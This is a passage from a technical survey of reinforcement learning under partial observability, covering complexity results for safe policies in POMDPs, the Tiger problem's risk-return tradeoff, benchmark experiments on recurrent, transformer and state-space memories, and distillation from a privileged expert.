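A model learned in this way is correct only up to a relabelling of the states, so somebody still has to work out which learned states are dangerous. Even a small error in a transition probability can also hide the difference between a transition that is impossible and one that has a one-in-a-million chance. The model can therefore be used in a bounded-risk calculation, but it can't by itself establish which transitions are possible, as a zero-risk proof requires.

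### From the theorems to deep networks

The lower bounds apply to any learner, including deep networks. An LSTM or a transformer that starts with no knowledge of the code will need about the number of tries given by the theorem to open a blank combination lock. Each upper bound is proved for a particular algorithm under particular assumptions, so it does not automatically apply to deep networks.

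Nearly all of these bounds assume finite sets of states, actions and observations. OMLE also needs to know the number of states and a value of $\alpha$ before it starts, and neither can be determined from camera images. The bounds for large observation spaces rely on assumptions about the set of value functions instead of counting states and observations. Steier warns that applying such results to the features a deep network has learned can give a false sense of security, since those features may violate the assumptions.

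OMLE takes an exact maximum over models and policies, whereas a deep agent improves one set of network weights in small steps and may stop at a poor solution. Deep agents also explore differently from OMLE. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that popular deep methods explore mostly by taking occasional random actions. On the 20-step lock, even when the state is fully visible, an agent that presses buttons at random until it first sees a reward has about a one-in-a-million chance of success per episode. To solve the lock in 40 episodes, an agent must deliberately return to the furthest good state it has found and try something new there.

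That kind of exploration also makes learning less safe. The $m$-step version of OMLE takes random actions from every point its policies can reach, and the data policy of Zhang and colleagues must give every action a minimum probability in every situation. The theorems bound the number of episodes an agent needs, but lost reward is the only harm they bound during those episodes.

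## What can be proved about safety when the state is hidden

A safety requirement applies to the actual state. For example, a robot must not be in the cell with the open stairwell, whatever its sensors report. When the state is visible, a computer can search for a safe action in each state separately. But when the state is hidden, the policy chooses actions from the history, which may fit several states, so the agent must take the same action in all of them. In the Tiger problem, each of the two states has a safe door, but it is a different door in each.

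### Which questions a computer can answer

When the model is completely known, so that the agent has nothing left to learn, the difficulty of finding a safe policy, or of showing that none exists, depends on exactly what the policy has to achieve. The results below come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009), and the summary of later work in *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025).

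| Question about a known model | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy earn a given return over a fixed number of steps? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a policy avoid the bad states for ever with at least a given probability? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Can the probability of reaching a goal be brought as close to 1 as desired? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
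| Can a policy reach the goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a policy ensure, with probability 1, that the agent enters bad states only finitely often? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

With a fixed number of steps there are finitely many histories, so a computer can in principle compare every policy. A bounded-risk question about a mission of fixed length is PSPACE-complete, because it can be stated as a reward problem in which a mission earns 1 if it avoids every bad state and 0 otherwise. Solving a PSPACE-complete problem takes only a polynomial amount of memory.

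Without a time limit, the same question becomes undecidable. A computer can work out the highest probability of staying safe for 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. Each result is an upper limit on the probability of staying safe forever, and this limit never rises as the number of steps grows. But there is no general method for calculating how much further it will fall.

*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) traces the undecidability to agents that observe nothing, whose policy is just a list of actions. No algorithm can always tell whether some list reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Allowing approximate answers doesn't help. Even if we know that either some list succeeds at least 90% of the time or no list succeeds more than 10% of the time, no algorithm can always tell which is true.

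Discounting makes approximate answers possible because events in the distant future hardly count. This suits rewards better than safety, because few safety requirements allow a disaster to count for less if it happens later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. A discount factor close to 1 would reduce the distortion, but Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) point out in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that it drastically limits the size of problem such methods can handle.

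The Tiger problem shows how the third and fourth questions differ. If the agent listens long enough before opening a door, it can bring the risk below any positive number, but never to zero. In general, a computer can decide whether zero risk is possible, but not whether the risk can be made arbitrarily small. "EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm exists and that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Complexity theorists have proved this exponential lower bound, but only conjecture that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time.

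These are results about finding a policy. Checking a given finite-state controller against a known model remains easy.

### Why zero risk depends only on the belief support

The zero-risk question is decidable because the exact probabilities don't matter to it. If an agent with belief $b$ follows policy $\pi$, its risk is an average over the states it might be in:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\pi}(\text{bad}) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi}(\text{bad}).$$

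No term in the sum is negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. The policy therefore has zero risk from $b$ exactly when it has zero risk from each state with $b(s) > 0$. Changing one positive value of $b(s)$ to another doesn't affect whether the risk is zero. The same is true of positive transition probabilities, since a path to a bad state has positive probability whenever each of its steps does.

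That leaves a finite problem. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief support $B$ becomes

$$B' = \{\,s' : O(s',a,o) > 0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\,\}.$$

Junges and colleagues call a belief support winning if some policy that starts from it reaches the goal with probability one and a bad state with probability zero. A winning region is a set of winning belief supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, a computer can find the maximal region as follows:

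1. Start with every belief support that contains no bad state.
2. Remove each support from which every action might lead to a support outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

If there is also a goal, every support in the region needs a route to the goal that stays inside the region. An agent will reach the goal with probability one if it never leaves such a region and keeps trying all the actions that can't take it out. A shield can keep the agent inside by blocking every other action.

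Junges and colleagues describe a maze with a corridor along the top and three branches leading down from it. The goal is at the bottom of the middle branch, and bad states are at the bottom of the other two. The cells halfway down the branches all look the same. Suppose the agent starts halfway down one of the outer branches and doesn't know which. It can go up, see whether it is in the left or right corner, walk to the middle and go down. On the way down it passes a cell that looks just like its starting cell, but this time it must go down instead of up. So the agent needs memory, but it runs no risk, because the corner shows which branch it started in.

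Any subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy still works when fewer states are possible, but the union of two winning supports may not be winning. Suppose the aim in the Tiger problem is to open one door safely. An agent that knows which door hides the tiger can open the other, so each single-state support is winning, but the support containing both states is not.

The policy may need an enormous memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with hidden loops whose lengths are the first $n$ prime numbers. The agent enters one of the loops at random and can't tell which. At each step it has an even chance of returning to a visible starting state. Action $i$ is fatal in the last position of loop $i$, and an extra action is safe only in the last position of a loop. To stay safe, the agent has to count its steps until it reaches a number divisible by all the primes.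 At that step any of the numbered actions might be fatal, so it must take the extra one. Five loops have 28 positions in total and require the agent to count to 2,310, while ten loops have 129 positions and require it to count to about 6.5 billion.

This result matters only because the requirement has no time limit. In the five-loop version, the chance of staying in a loop for 2,310 steps is about 1 in $10^{695}$. An agent that stopped counting at 100 would be safe in any realistic period of use, but if it ran forever, it would fail with probability one.

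*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) observes that many problems need far less memory. A program can save work by looking for simple policies first. Junges and colleagues use a solver that searches for a policy that wins without memory from some supports, then treats these supports as additional goals and searches again. The method works on POMDPs with billions of belief supports. It may miss part of the maximal winning region, but every support it finds is winning. An agent confined to the smaller region stays safe, though it may have to forgo other safe actions that would earn more reward.

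How much of the model must be right depends on the requirement. Carr and colleagues show that a guarantee of avoiding bad states still holds if the model includes impossible transitions, as long as it omits no possible ones. A guarantee of reaching a goal requires the exact set of possible transitions, because the agent might otherwise wait forever for one that can't happen.

Belief supports are not enough to answer bounded-risk questions. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system moves at random into one of two states that look alike. In one it stays safe for ever, but from the other it can fall into a bad state. The system therefore has a positive chance of staying safe for ever, and the longer it survives, the more likely it is to be in the safe state. But the support contains both states throughout, so tracking only the support means treating the danger as equally present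 at every step, which leads to the false conclusion that the system is certain to fail eventually.

### Risk and return in the Tiger problem

Since no rule that opens a door in the Tiger problem has zero risk, the agent has to choose how much risk to take. Suppose that it will open only one door and does not discount. It listens until one side leads by $k$ sounds and then opens the opposite door. By Bayes' rule, its risk of meeting the tiger is then

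$$r_k = \frac{0.15^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k} = \frac{1}{1 + (17/3)^k}.$$

The mean number of listens, $n_k$, follows from the average progress per sound. Each sound moves the count one step towards the tiger's true side with probability 0.85 and one step away with probability 0.15, an average gain of 0.7. When the agent stops, the true side leads by $k$ with probability $1 - r_k$ and trails by $k$ with probability $r_k$. The average final lead is therefore $k(1 - 2r_k)$, and dividing it by the gain per sound gives

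$$n_k = \frac{k(1 - 2r_k)}{0.7}.$$

The mean return is $10(1 - r_k) - 100\,r_k - n_k = 10 - 110\,r_k - n_k$. For $k = 2$ this is $10 - 3.322 - 2.685 = 3.99$. The last column of the table gives the mean return divided by the mean number of steps, $n_k + 1$, for the repeated game, in which the agent starts again after every opening.

| Lead required | Risk per opening | Mean listens | Mean return for one opening | Mean reward per step in the repeated game |
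|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.00 | −7.50 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7.14 | 2.84 | 0.35 |
| Never opens | 0 | No limit | Falls by 1 at every step | −1 |

For a single opening, return and safety improve together up to a lead of three, because the extra listening lowers return by less than the mistakes it prevents would. Beyond three, further safety lowers return, although a lead of four becomes better than a lead of three once the penalty for meeting the tiger exceeds about 316. No finite penalty makes zero risk the best choice, because an agent that never opens a door must keep listening, and its return falls without limit.

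In the repeated game the conflict starts earlier. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is optimal for this game with discounting. It also gives the highest reward per step, since an agent earns nothing while it listens. Requiring a lead of three would cut the risk per opening more than fivefold but reduce the reward per step by about 9%.

With any fixed lead, an agent that keeps opening doors will eventually meet the tiger. If it instead requires a lead of three before the first opening, four before the second, and so on, the risks add up to about 0.66% over infinitely many openings. But from the sixth opening on, the agent would lose reward on average because it would listen for so long. It would also have to count without limit, which no finite-state controller can do, so such a controller's risk per opening can't keep falling towards zero.

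Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, use a similar problem to show why the last question in the table of complexity results is so hard. The agent must act repeatedly and may make only finitely many mistakes. If it waits for $n$ identical signals in a row in round $n$, its chance of a mistake in that round falls to $1/2^n$, and with probability one the mistakes eventually stop. But the belief supports are the same in every round, so anyone who analyses only the supports will wrongly conclude that no policy can succeed.

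### Conditions for learning and conditions for zero risk

Listening in the Tiger problem meets the conditions that make learning feasible, with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 0.7, and it also meets a condition that makes planning feasible. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a sensor $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state. For listening, the rule is to believe the latest sound, and $\rho$ is 0.85. Efroni and colleagues use "decodability" differently, to mean that a window of observations determines the state exactly.

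For any fixed $\rho$, Dobson and colleagues can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in quasi-polynomial time. After four sounds, the chance that all four were wrong is 0.05%, so at least one was almost certainly right. The planner can't identify the correct sound, but it can store a probability for each possibility, which gives a compact substitute for the full history. The condition is weaker than $\gamma$-observability and easier to check, because finding the best $\rho$ for a given sensor takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

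If the final observation shows whether the agent has failed, a reward for finishing without failure lets the planner bring the risk over the episode to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, which is enough for many bounded-risk purposes. This does not help when the risk must be zero, because no amount of listening removes a state from the belief support. The planner also cannot set $\varepsilon$ to zero, because its running time grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

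When the possible states require different actions, the agent needs observations that rule some of them out. Belly and colleagues study "strongly revealing" POMDPs, in which every transition has a nonzero chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. This condition differs from the weakly revealing condition of Liu and colleagues, which noisy observations can satisfy. The occasional certain signals stop uncertainty from building up indefinitely, and the last question in the complexity table can then be decided by analysing belief supports. Asadi and colleagues show that an algorithm can then also approximate, in exponential time, the best achievable probability of success. If that probability can be brought arbitrarily close to 1, some policy reaches exactly 1.

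Belly and colleagues also describe a Tiger problem of this type, in which listening occasionally produces an unmistakable sound. The agent can then avoid all risk by listening until it hears that sound and opening the other door. If the sound comes with probability $c$ at each listen, the mean return for one opening is $10 - 1/c$, which is −90 at $c = 0.01$. $c$ would have to be about 21% to match the return of 5.16 from a lead of three in the original problem. The guarantee also depends on the special sound never being wrong. If it were wrong one time in a million, both states would stay in the belief support and the agent would again have only a bounded-risk guarantee, though a very good one.

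The combination lock with blank observations, by contrast, is very hard to learn, but anyone who has the model can open it with no risk, because the model includes the code. The transitions are deterministic and the starting state is known, so the belief support never contains more than one state.

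## Experiments on memory: which agents cope, and how we know

The theorems don't predict how well a particular network will do on a particular task after a realistic amount of training. To find out, researchers train agents in simulation and compare their average returns. Results can differ a lot between runs, so they repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events during training. The hard part is telling how much of a difference in score comes from memory.

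### From deep recurrent Q-learning to tuned baselines

Hausknecht and Stone tested a Deep Q-Network with an LSTM layer, which they called a deep recurrent Q-network. In flickering Pong, with about half the frames blanked out, it averaged 12.1 points, while a network that took stacked frames averaged −9.9. But across ten flickering games the recurrent agent had no consistent advantage, and in the shooting game Beam Rider it scored 618 to the other network's 1,686. Hausknecht and Stone also trained both agents on normal games and then made the screen flicker. Both lost points, but the recurrent agent kept a larger share of its score.

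Later papers often reported that recurrent baseline agents did badly against methods designed for one kind of hidden state. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, showed that poor implementation explained much of the poor results. They tuned a recurrent agent and ran it on the benchmarks of six specialised methods. It did about as well as those methods, or better, in 18 of 21 environments.

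Small design choices had large effects. Most agents of this kind have one network that chooses actions and another that estimates returns. When the two shared a recurrent memory, the agent failed to learn two simple tasks that it could learn with separate memories, probably because the corrections from estimating returns were much larger than those from choosing actions. The table gives three other changes, each on the simulated robot where it made the most difference. TD3 and SAC are learning algorithms that reuse stored experience.

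| Change | Robot and what it observes | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its past rewards as input | Walker, positions only | 982 | 1,345 |
| Replace TD3 with SAC | Ant, positions only | 311 | 2,124 |
| Train on 5 steps at a time instead of 64 | Walker, velocities only | 121 | 264 |

Switching between an LSTM and a GRU usually made little difference. Comparing two types of memory can therefore mislead if researchers tuned one agent more carefully than the other.

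### Remembering and credit assignment

An agent that needs an old observation faces two problems. It has to keep the information, and it has to learn which of its earlier actions led to a later reward, which researchers call credit assignment. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, point out that many earlier tests of one ability also required the other. They define the credit assignment length of a history $h$ as

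$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a)\ \text{for every non-optimal action } a\,\},$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $G_n(h,a)$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ now. In other words, it is the number of steps before the best action starts to pay off.

They then built two versions of the T-Maze, a long corridor that ends in a junction. A sign near the start tells the agent which way to turn at the end. In the passive version, the agent sees the sign on its first step. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind schedule, so it soon learns to walk to the junction and only has to remember the sign. The credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the sign is one step from the start, away from the junction. The detour brings a reward only at the final turn, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode.

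Transformer agents solved the passive version even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they earned less than the 0.5 that an agent gets by walking to the junction and guessing. In the active version, both types failed at 250 steps. The transformers reached the junction and had remembered the sign for longer than that in the passive version, so the remaining obstacle was learning that the detour was worthwhile. Extra layers helped at up to about 100 steps, but not beyond.

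Transformers also learned more slowly than LSTMs over 1.5 million steps on most of the simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, where a memory of a few steps is enough.

The T-Maze requires an agent to remember one unchanging fact, but other tasks require it to update a fact at every step, as a robot does when it tracks its position from its own movements. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, tested this second kind of memory with tasks built from regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many memory states can recognise. In one task the agent has to track whether a count is odd or even. A recurrent network can do this by flipping one stored bit each time the count goes up, whereas a transformer has to recompute the answer from its whole window.

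All the networks handled short inputs. As the inputs grew longer, the LSTM fitted the tasks best, then a linear recurrent network, and then the transformer. The hardest task amounts to tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Lu and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed depth must fail at this task at some input length. The transformer's long recall in the T-Maze is therefore not evidence that it can keep a belief up to date.

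### POBAX and the test for memory-improvability

One way to check whether a task needs memory is to compare agents with an "oracle" that sees the state. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov did this and found that their recurrent agents often beat the oracles. Seeing the state can't reduce the best achievable return, so something else must have limited the oracles' performance. The researchers blamed the settings, which they had tuned for the recurrent agents.

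That can't be the whole explanation, because Tao and colleagues saw the same reversal in tasks including Ant and Walker with positions only, even though they had tuned the learning rate and one other setting separately for each agent. Recurrent networks seem to be easier to train on these tasks for reasons unrelated to the hidden state. If so, a recurrent agent's lead over a memoryless one doesn't prove that it is using its memory to make up for missing information.

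Tao and colleagues found that network width and the number of parallel environments also affect scores. On Walker with velocities only, widening the networks from 32 to 64 to 256 units kept raising returns, though by less each time. In a maze task, agents generally did better with 256 parallel copies of the environment than with 64, for the same total number of steps. Running more copies gave them larger batches of data but fewer updates.

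Their benchmark, POBAX, is meant to control for such effects. They call a task memory-improvable if agents given more information about the state do better than agents given less, with other factors roughly equal. To test for this, they fix general settings such as network width for each task and train two agents. A memoryless agent given the ordinary observations sets a performance floor, and an agent given more of the state sets a ceiling. If the gap is large, a memory agent that scores above the floor probably does so by recovering missing information.

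POBAX also aims for variety. Tao and colleagues distinguish eight forms of partial observability, which can overlap:

| Form | What the agent lacks | Tasks in POBAX |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Exact readings | None with this label |
| Visual occlusion | Things out of view | Ant and HalfCheetah from camera images; Crafter |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The condition or whereabouts of objects | T-Maze; RockSample; Crafter |
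| Spatial uncertainty | Its own position, or a map | Battleship; mazes; Crafter |
| Moment features | Positions or velocities | Walker and HalfCheetah with velocities only; the camera tasks |
| Unknown opposition | Other agents' policies | Left to multi-agent benchmarks |
| Episode nonstationarity | Facts that change between episodes | Battleship; mazes |
| Needle in a haystack | A long list of unrelated facts | Left out as a pure test of memory length |

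In RockSample, a rover gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and −10 for sampling a bad rock. It can check a rock from a distance with a sensor whose accuracy falls from 100% at the rock to 75% at the greatest possible distance. In the POBAX version of Crafter, a survival game, the player's inventory is hidden, so the agent has to remember what it has collected.

Tao and colleagues tested three memory agents: recurrent PPO with a GRU, the same agent with an extra training objective called the λ-discrepancy, and PPO with a Transformer-XL, which stores its internal activations from earlier steps to look further back. With 30 seeds per task, all three scored above the memoryless floor but below the ceiling. The researchers left out a third, larger maze, which combines a hidden position with rare, hard-to-find rewards, because none of the agents could learn it.

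The distance to the ceiling means different things in different tasks, because the ceiling is defined differently. In Battleship, it is the calculated score of an optimal player who remembers every shot but can't see the ships, so a perfect memory could close the gap. In the camera tasks, the ceiling agent receives the robot's actual positions and velocities instead of images, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning from images. In RockSample and the two velocity-only tasks, Tao and colleagues gave the ceiling agent a recurrent network because it performed better. The floor agents had no recurrence, so some of the distance between floor and ceiling may come from the network type.

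Training lengths ranged from 1 million steps for a T-Maze with a ten-cell corridor to 500 million for Crafter, which gives an idea of how many samples these tasks require. Even 1 million steps allows tens of thousands of T-Maze episodes in which to learn to remember a single bit, although agents may have learned it well before the end of training.

### The λ-discrepancy: a sign that memory is missing

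POBAX's designers can measure what an agent lacks because they have access to the hidden state, which an agent in training usually doesn't have. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) found a signal of partial observability that the agent can compute from its own experience.

The value of an observation is the expected return after it, and it can be estimated in two ways. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns that followed the observation. A one-step estimate averages the next reward plus the current value estimate for the next observation. The one-step method assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant about the past. If it does, the two estimates converge to the same value.

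In an example T-Maze, a blue start means the reward is up and a red start means it is down. The correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and there is no discounting. Suppose the agent has no memory and chooses up with probability 2/3 whatever colour it saw.

1. After a blue start the agent turns the right way 2/3 of the time, so the Monte Carlo value of blue is 2/3. For red it is 1/3.
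2. The junction looks the same in both cases. Averaged over blue and red starts, its value is 1/2.
3. The one-step method passes this 1/2 back along the corridor, so it gives both blue and red a value of 1/2.
4. For each colour the two estimates differ by 1/6, which shows that the observations leave something out.
5. If the agent stores the colour in one bit of memory, it can distinguish two kinds of junction, with values 2/3 and 1/3. The one-step method passes these back to the right colours, and the difference disappears.

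In general, an estimate can use the actual rewards for $n$ steps and an estimated value after that. If $g_{t:t+n}$ is the resulting $n$-step return, the method known as TD(λ) averages over all $n$:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1} g_{t:t+n}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step method, and letting $\lambda$ approach 1 gives Monte Carlo. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values $Q$ obtained with two settings of $\lambda$, $\lVert Q^{\lambda_1} - Q^{\lambda_2} \rVert$.

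Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy in a fully observed environment. In a POMDP it can be zero by coincidence. For example, if the agent above went up exactly half the time, every estimate would be 1/2. But they prove that if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, then almost every policy does, so a small random change to the policy would reveal the partial observability.

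In rare environments, no policy reveals it. In one, the agent sees two colours in turn and should go up only if they match. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so both methods give every observation a value of zero. Adding a bit of memory with random contents usually breaks the symmetry.

Allen and colleagues train a deep agent by attaching two value networks with different settings of λ to the same GRU memory and penalising the squared difference between their outputs. Each network also has its usual training objective, which discourages the two from agreeing on a wrong value. The easiest way to satisfy all the objectives is for the memory to store what the observations leave out. The theorems apply to fully converged estimates, which the agent doesn't have during training, so experiments are needed to show whether this works.

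The extra objective, which penalises the difference between two value networks, gave significantly better final scores than plain recurrent PPO in all four test environments: Battleship, two sizes of RockSample, and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, with 30 runs each. On the larger RockSample, the plain agent learned to leave the grid at once for the reward of 10 and never improved. Agents with two value networks but no penalty never came out best in the search over settings, which suggests that the penalty itself was responsible for the gains. *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and trains the agent to describe its hidden situation, but this needs a simulator that supplies the correct description.

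### Complex-valued and state-space memories

A recurrent network transforms its memory vector at every step. If each step shrinks the vector by 5%, only about 2% of its length is left after 75 steps, and if each step stretches it by 5%, it grows 39-fold. The corrections that training sends back through time shrink or grow in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* tries to avoid this with a memory of complex numbers and the update

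$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(U h_t + V x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $U$ is a unitary matrix, which rotates a vector without changing its length. The input and $\sigma$ can still change the length, so the protection is only partial.

The paper compares three such memories with a GRU on seven POBAX tasks, using five seeds. The gains were largest on Crafter, where two of the new memories far outscored the GRU agents. On RockSample, both the plain GRU agent and the one with the λ-discrepancy objective levelled off near a return of 12, little more than the reward for leaving the grid. The best complex-valued memory reached about twice that return on the smaller grid. On HalfCheetah, all the methods performed about equally. One of the new memories did best by far on Walker but failed to learn Crafter.

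These comparisons somewhat favour the new memories. On every task except Crafter, the researchers tuned the new memories but ran the GRU agents with POBAX's supplied settings. On Crafter, they could not reproduce POBAX's own results, which casts some doubt on the largest gain. Their GRU results for RockSample also seem inconsistent with those of Allen and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from the λ-discrepancy there. Given the history of badly tuned baselines, a twofold gain with five seeds is promising but needs to be replicated.

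Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory in Reinforcement Learning*, tested every network with the same settings and ten seeds. Besides the GRU and LSTM, they tested RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, both simplified relatives of the transformer, and Mamba-2, a state-space model. These three keep a fixed-size memory and update it by a rule that is linear in the memory, so training can process many steps in parallel.

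The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the agent must find an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe. In the second, it must look for an object near the start and recall it at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In the third, it sees ten symbols and must recall them in reverse order. Some agents received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for observations unlike those they had already seen in the episode. The table gives success rates in percent for one of the two bonuses tested.

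| Memory | Hidden path | Hidden path, with bonus | Distant object | Distant object, with bonus | Ten symbols | Ten symbols, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 50 | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 50 | 98 | 91 | 93 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 49 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 76 | 97 | 33 | 31 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 86 | 76 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

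None of the five memories is best on every test. The GRU and LSTM recall the ten symbols far better than the others, yet they gain almost nothing from exploring the hidden path. Mamba-2 scores highest on the distant object without the bonus, but lowest of the five memories with it. Testing only one of these columns could produce almost any ranking. Using the same settings for every network removes one source of bias, but those settings may suit some networks better than others.

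Frequent rewards also helped, but only if they were given for what the agent needed to remember. For RetNet without a bonus, a small reward for each step of real progress on the hidden path raised the success rate from 16% to 75%. When Malegaonkar and colleagues instead rewarded all five memory agents for returning to cells they already knew, their success rates fell to between 2% and 7%.

A small penalty had the most drastic effect. Malegaonkar and colleagues deducted 1/128 of the final reward for each step off the path, which by their account leaves the best policy unchanged. Without an exploration bonus, every agent's success rate fell to zero. The agents almost never stepped off the path, because they learned to stay on cells they knew to be safe until time ran out, much like a Tiger agent that never opens a door. With either bonus, the memory agents explored again.

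### Learned world models

Another option is to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. A common design, the recurrent state-space model, predicts its next internal state from the last one and the action, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. The Bayesian belief update has the same two stages, but the recurrent state-space model learns both from data.

When an image nearly reveals the state, the model can rely on the image to correct its predictions and never learn to predict well. A planner looks several steps ahead, where there are no images yet, so it depends entirely on the predictions. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, therefore hid random parts of each image during training. In tests with whole images, planning improved on three of four simulated control tasks. It stayed about the same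 on the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because the pole already leaves the camera's view at times.

This experiment compares two ways of training one type of model, so it doesn't show whether world models beat recurrent agents. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov compared a recurrent agent with VRM, a method that learns a model of the environment. The recurrent agent outperformed VRM in six of eight robot tasks and trained five times faster. But VRM dates from 2020, and newer world models may do better.

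### Average scores and rare failures

None of these experiments estimates the probability that a trained agent reaches a state its designers want to rule out, and average returns can be high even when such failures occur. In POBAX's T-Maze, the reward is 4 for the right turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Ignoring discounting, an agent that turns the wrong way once in 100 episodes scores only about 1% less than a perfect one. That is a good benchmark result, but the same error rate would be too high if the wrong turn led to an open stairwell.

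Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov came closest to measuring safety. They tested agents on simulated robots whose density and friction varied between episodes, and recorded the average return in the worst 10% of conditions. On the Cheetah robot, their recurrent agent, trained only to maximise average return, beat a method designed to maximise worst-case return. Here a memory that could identify the robot's hidden properties improved performance in both typical and bad conditions. However, an average over the worst 10% does not bound the probability of a rare failure, such as one that happens once in a thousand runs.

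A confidence interval over 30 seeds describes the average result of a training method, but a user relies on one trained network. Mamba-2 averaged a 76% success rate on the distant object, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between seeds, so some trained agents were much worse than the average. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested each saved policy on 20 episodes. Even a policy that succeeded in all 20 could, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate as high as 14%. Pooling many policies makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about any one of them.

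The λ-discrepancy has a similar weakness as a check on safety. Deep agents estimate it as a mean squared difference over the situations they visit. Suppose missing memory changes the value estimate by 100 in a dangerous situation that occurs once in a million steps. This adds $100^2/10^6 = 0.01$ to the mean, as much as an error of 0.1 at every step. An agent could therefore bring the discrepancy close to zero and still lack the memory it needs in that situation.

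## Training with the hidden state visible: theory and experiments

Researchers usually train agents in a simulator, which tracks the hidden state even though the finished agent will never see it. Using this privileged information can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs to reach its best possible return, but it doesn't raise that return, because the finished policy must still act on observations. In distillation, the agent learns to copy an expert that has access to the state. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the agent learns by trial and error, and only the network that evaluates its actions receives the state.

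### Copying an expert

The expert is a policy trained on the state by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it needs no memory. A second policy, the student, then learns to predict the expert's actions from observations. The simplest way to do this, behaviour cloning, is to record the expert at work and train the student on the recordings. But a student that makes a mistake may end up in a situation the expert never got into, and the recordings don't cover what to do there. A method called DAgger avoids this by letting the student act during training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop of this kind:

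1. Run an episode in which the expert chooses some of the actions and the student chooses the rest.
2. At every step, record what the student has observed and what the expert would do in the hidden state.
3. Add these records to all the earlier ones and retrain the student.
4. Repeat, leaving more and more of the actions to the student.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, worked out what a student with enough capacity and data learns from this procedure. If $b(s)$ is the belief after history $h$ and $\pi^E$ is the expert, the student's policy is

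$$\hat\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi^E(a \mid s).$$

The student takes each action as often as the expert would, averaged over the states the student might be in. If the history reveals the state, the student does exactly what the expert does.

### The expert that can see the weak ice

Warrington and colleagues show how serious this problem can be, using the example of an agent that has to cross a frozen lake. The expert knows where the weak ice is, so it avoids it while walking straight across. The student sees an image that doesn't show the weak ice, so it should take the longer route round the lake. But the expert never goes round, so the student learns to walk across without knowing where the weak ice is. In their simulation the weak ice is in one of nine squares. A straight walk over a three-by-three grid crosses three of them, so it would hit the weak ice about a third of the time.

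In a second task, the student can press a button that shows which way to go. The expert already knows the way and never presses the button, so the student doesn't learn to press it either and heads straight for one of the possible goals.

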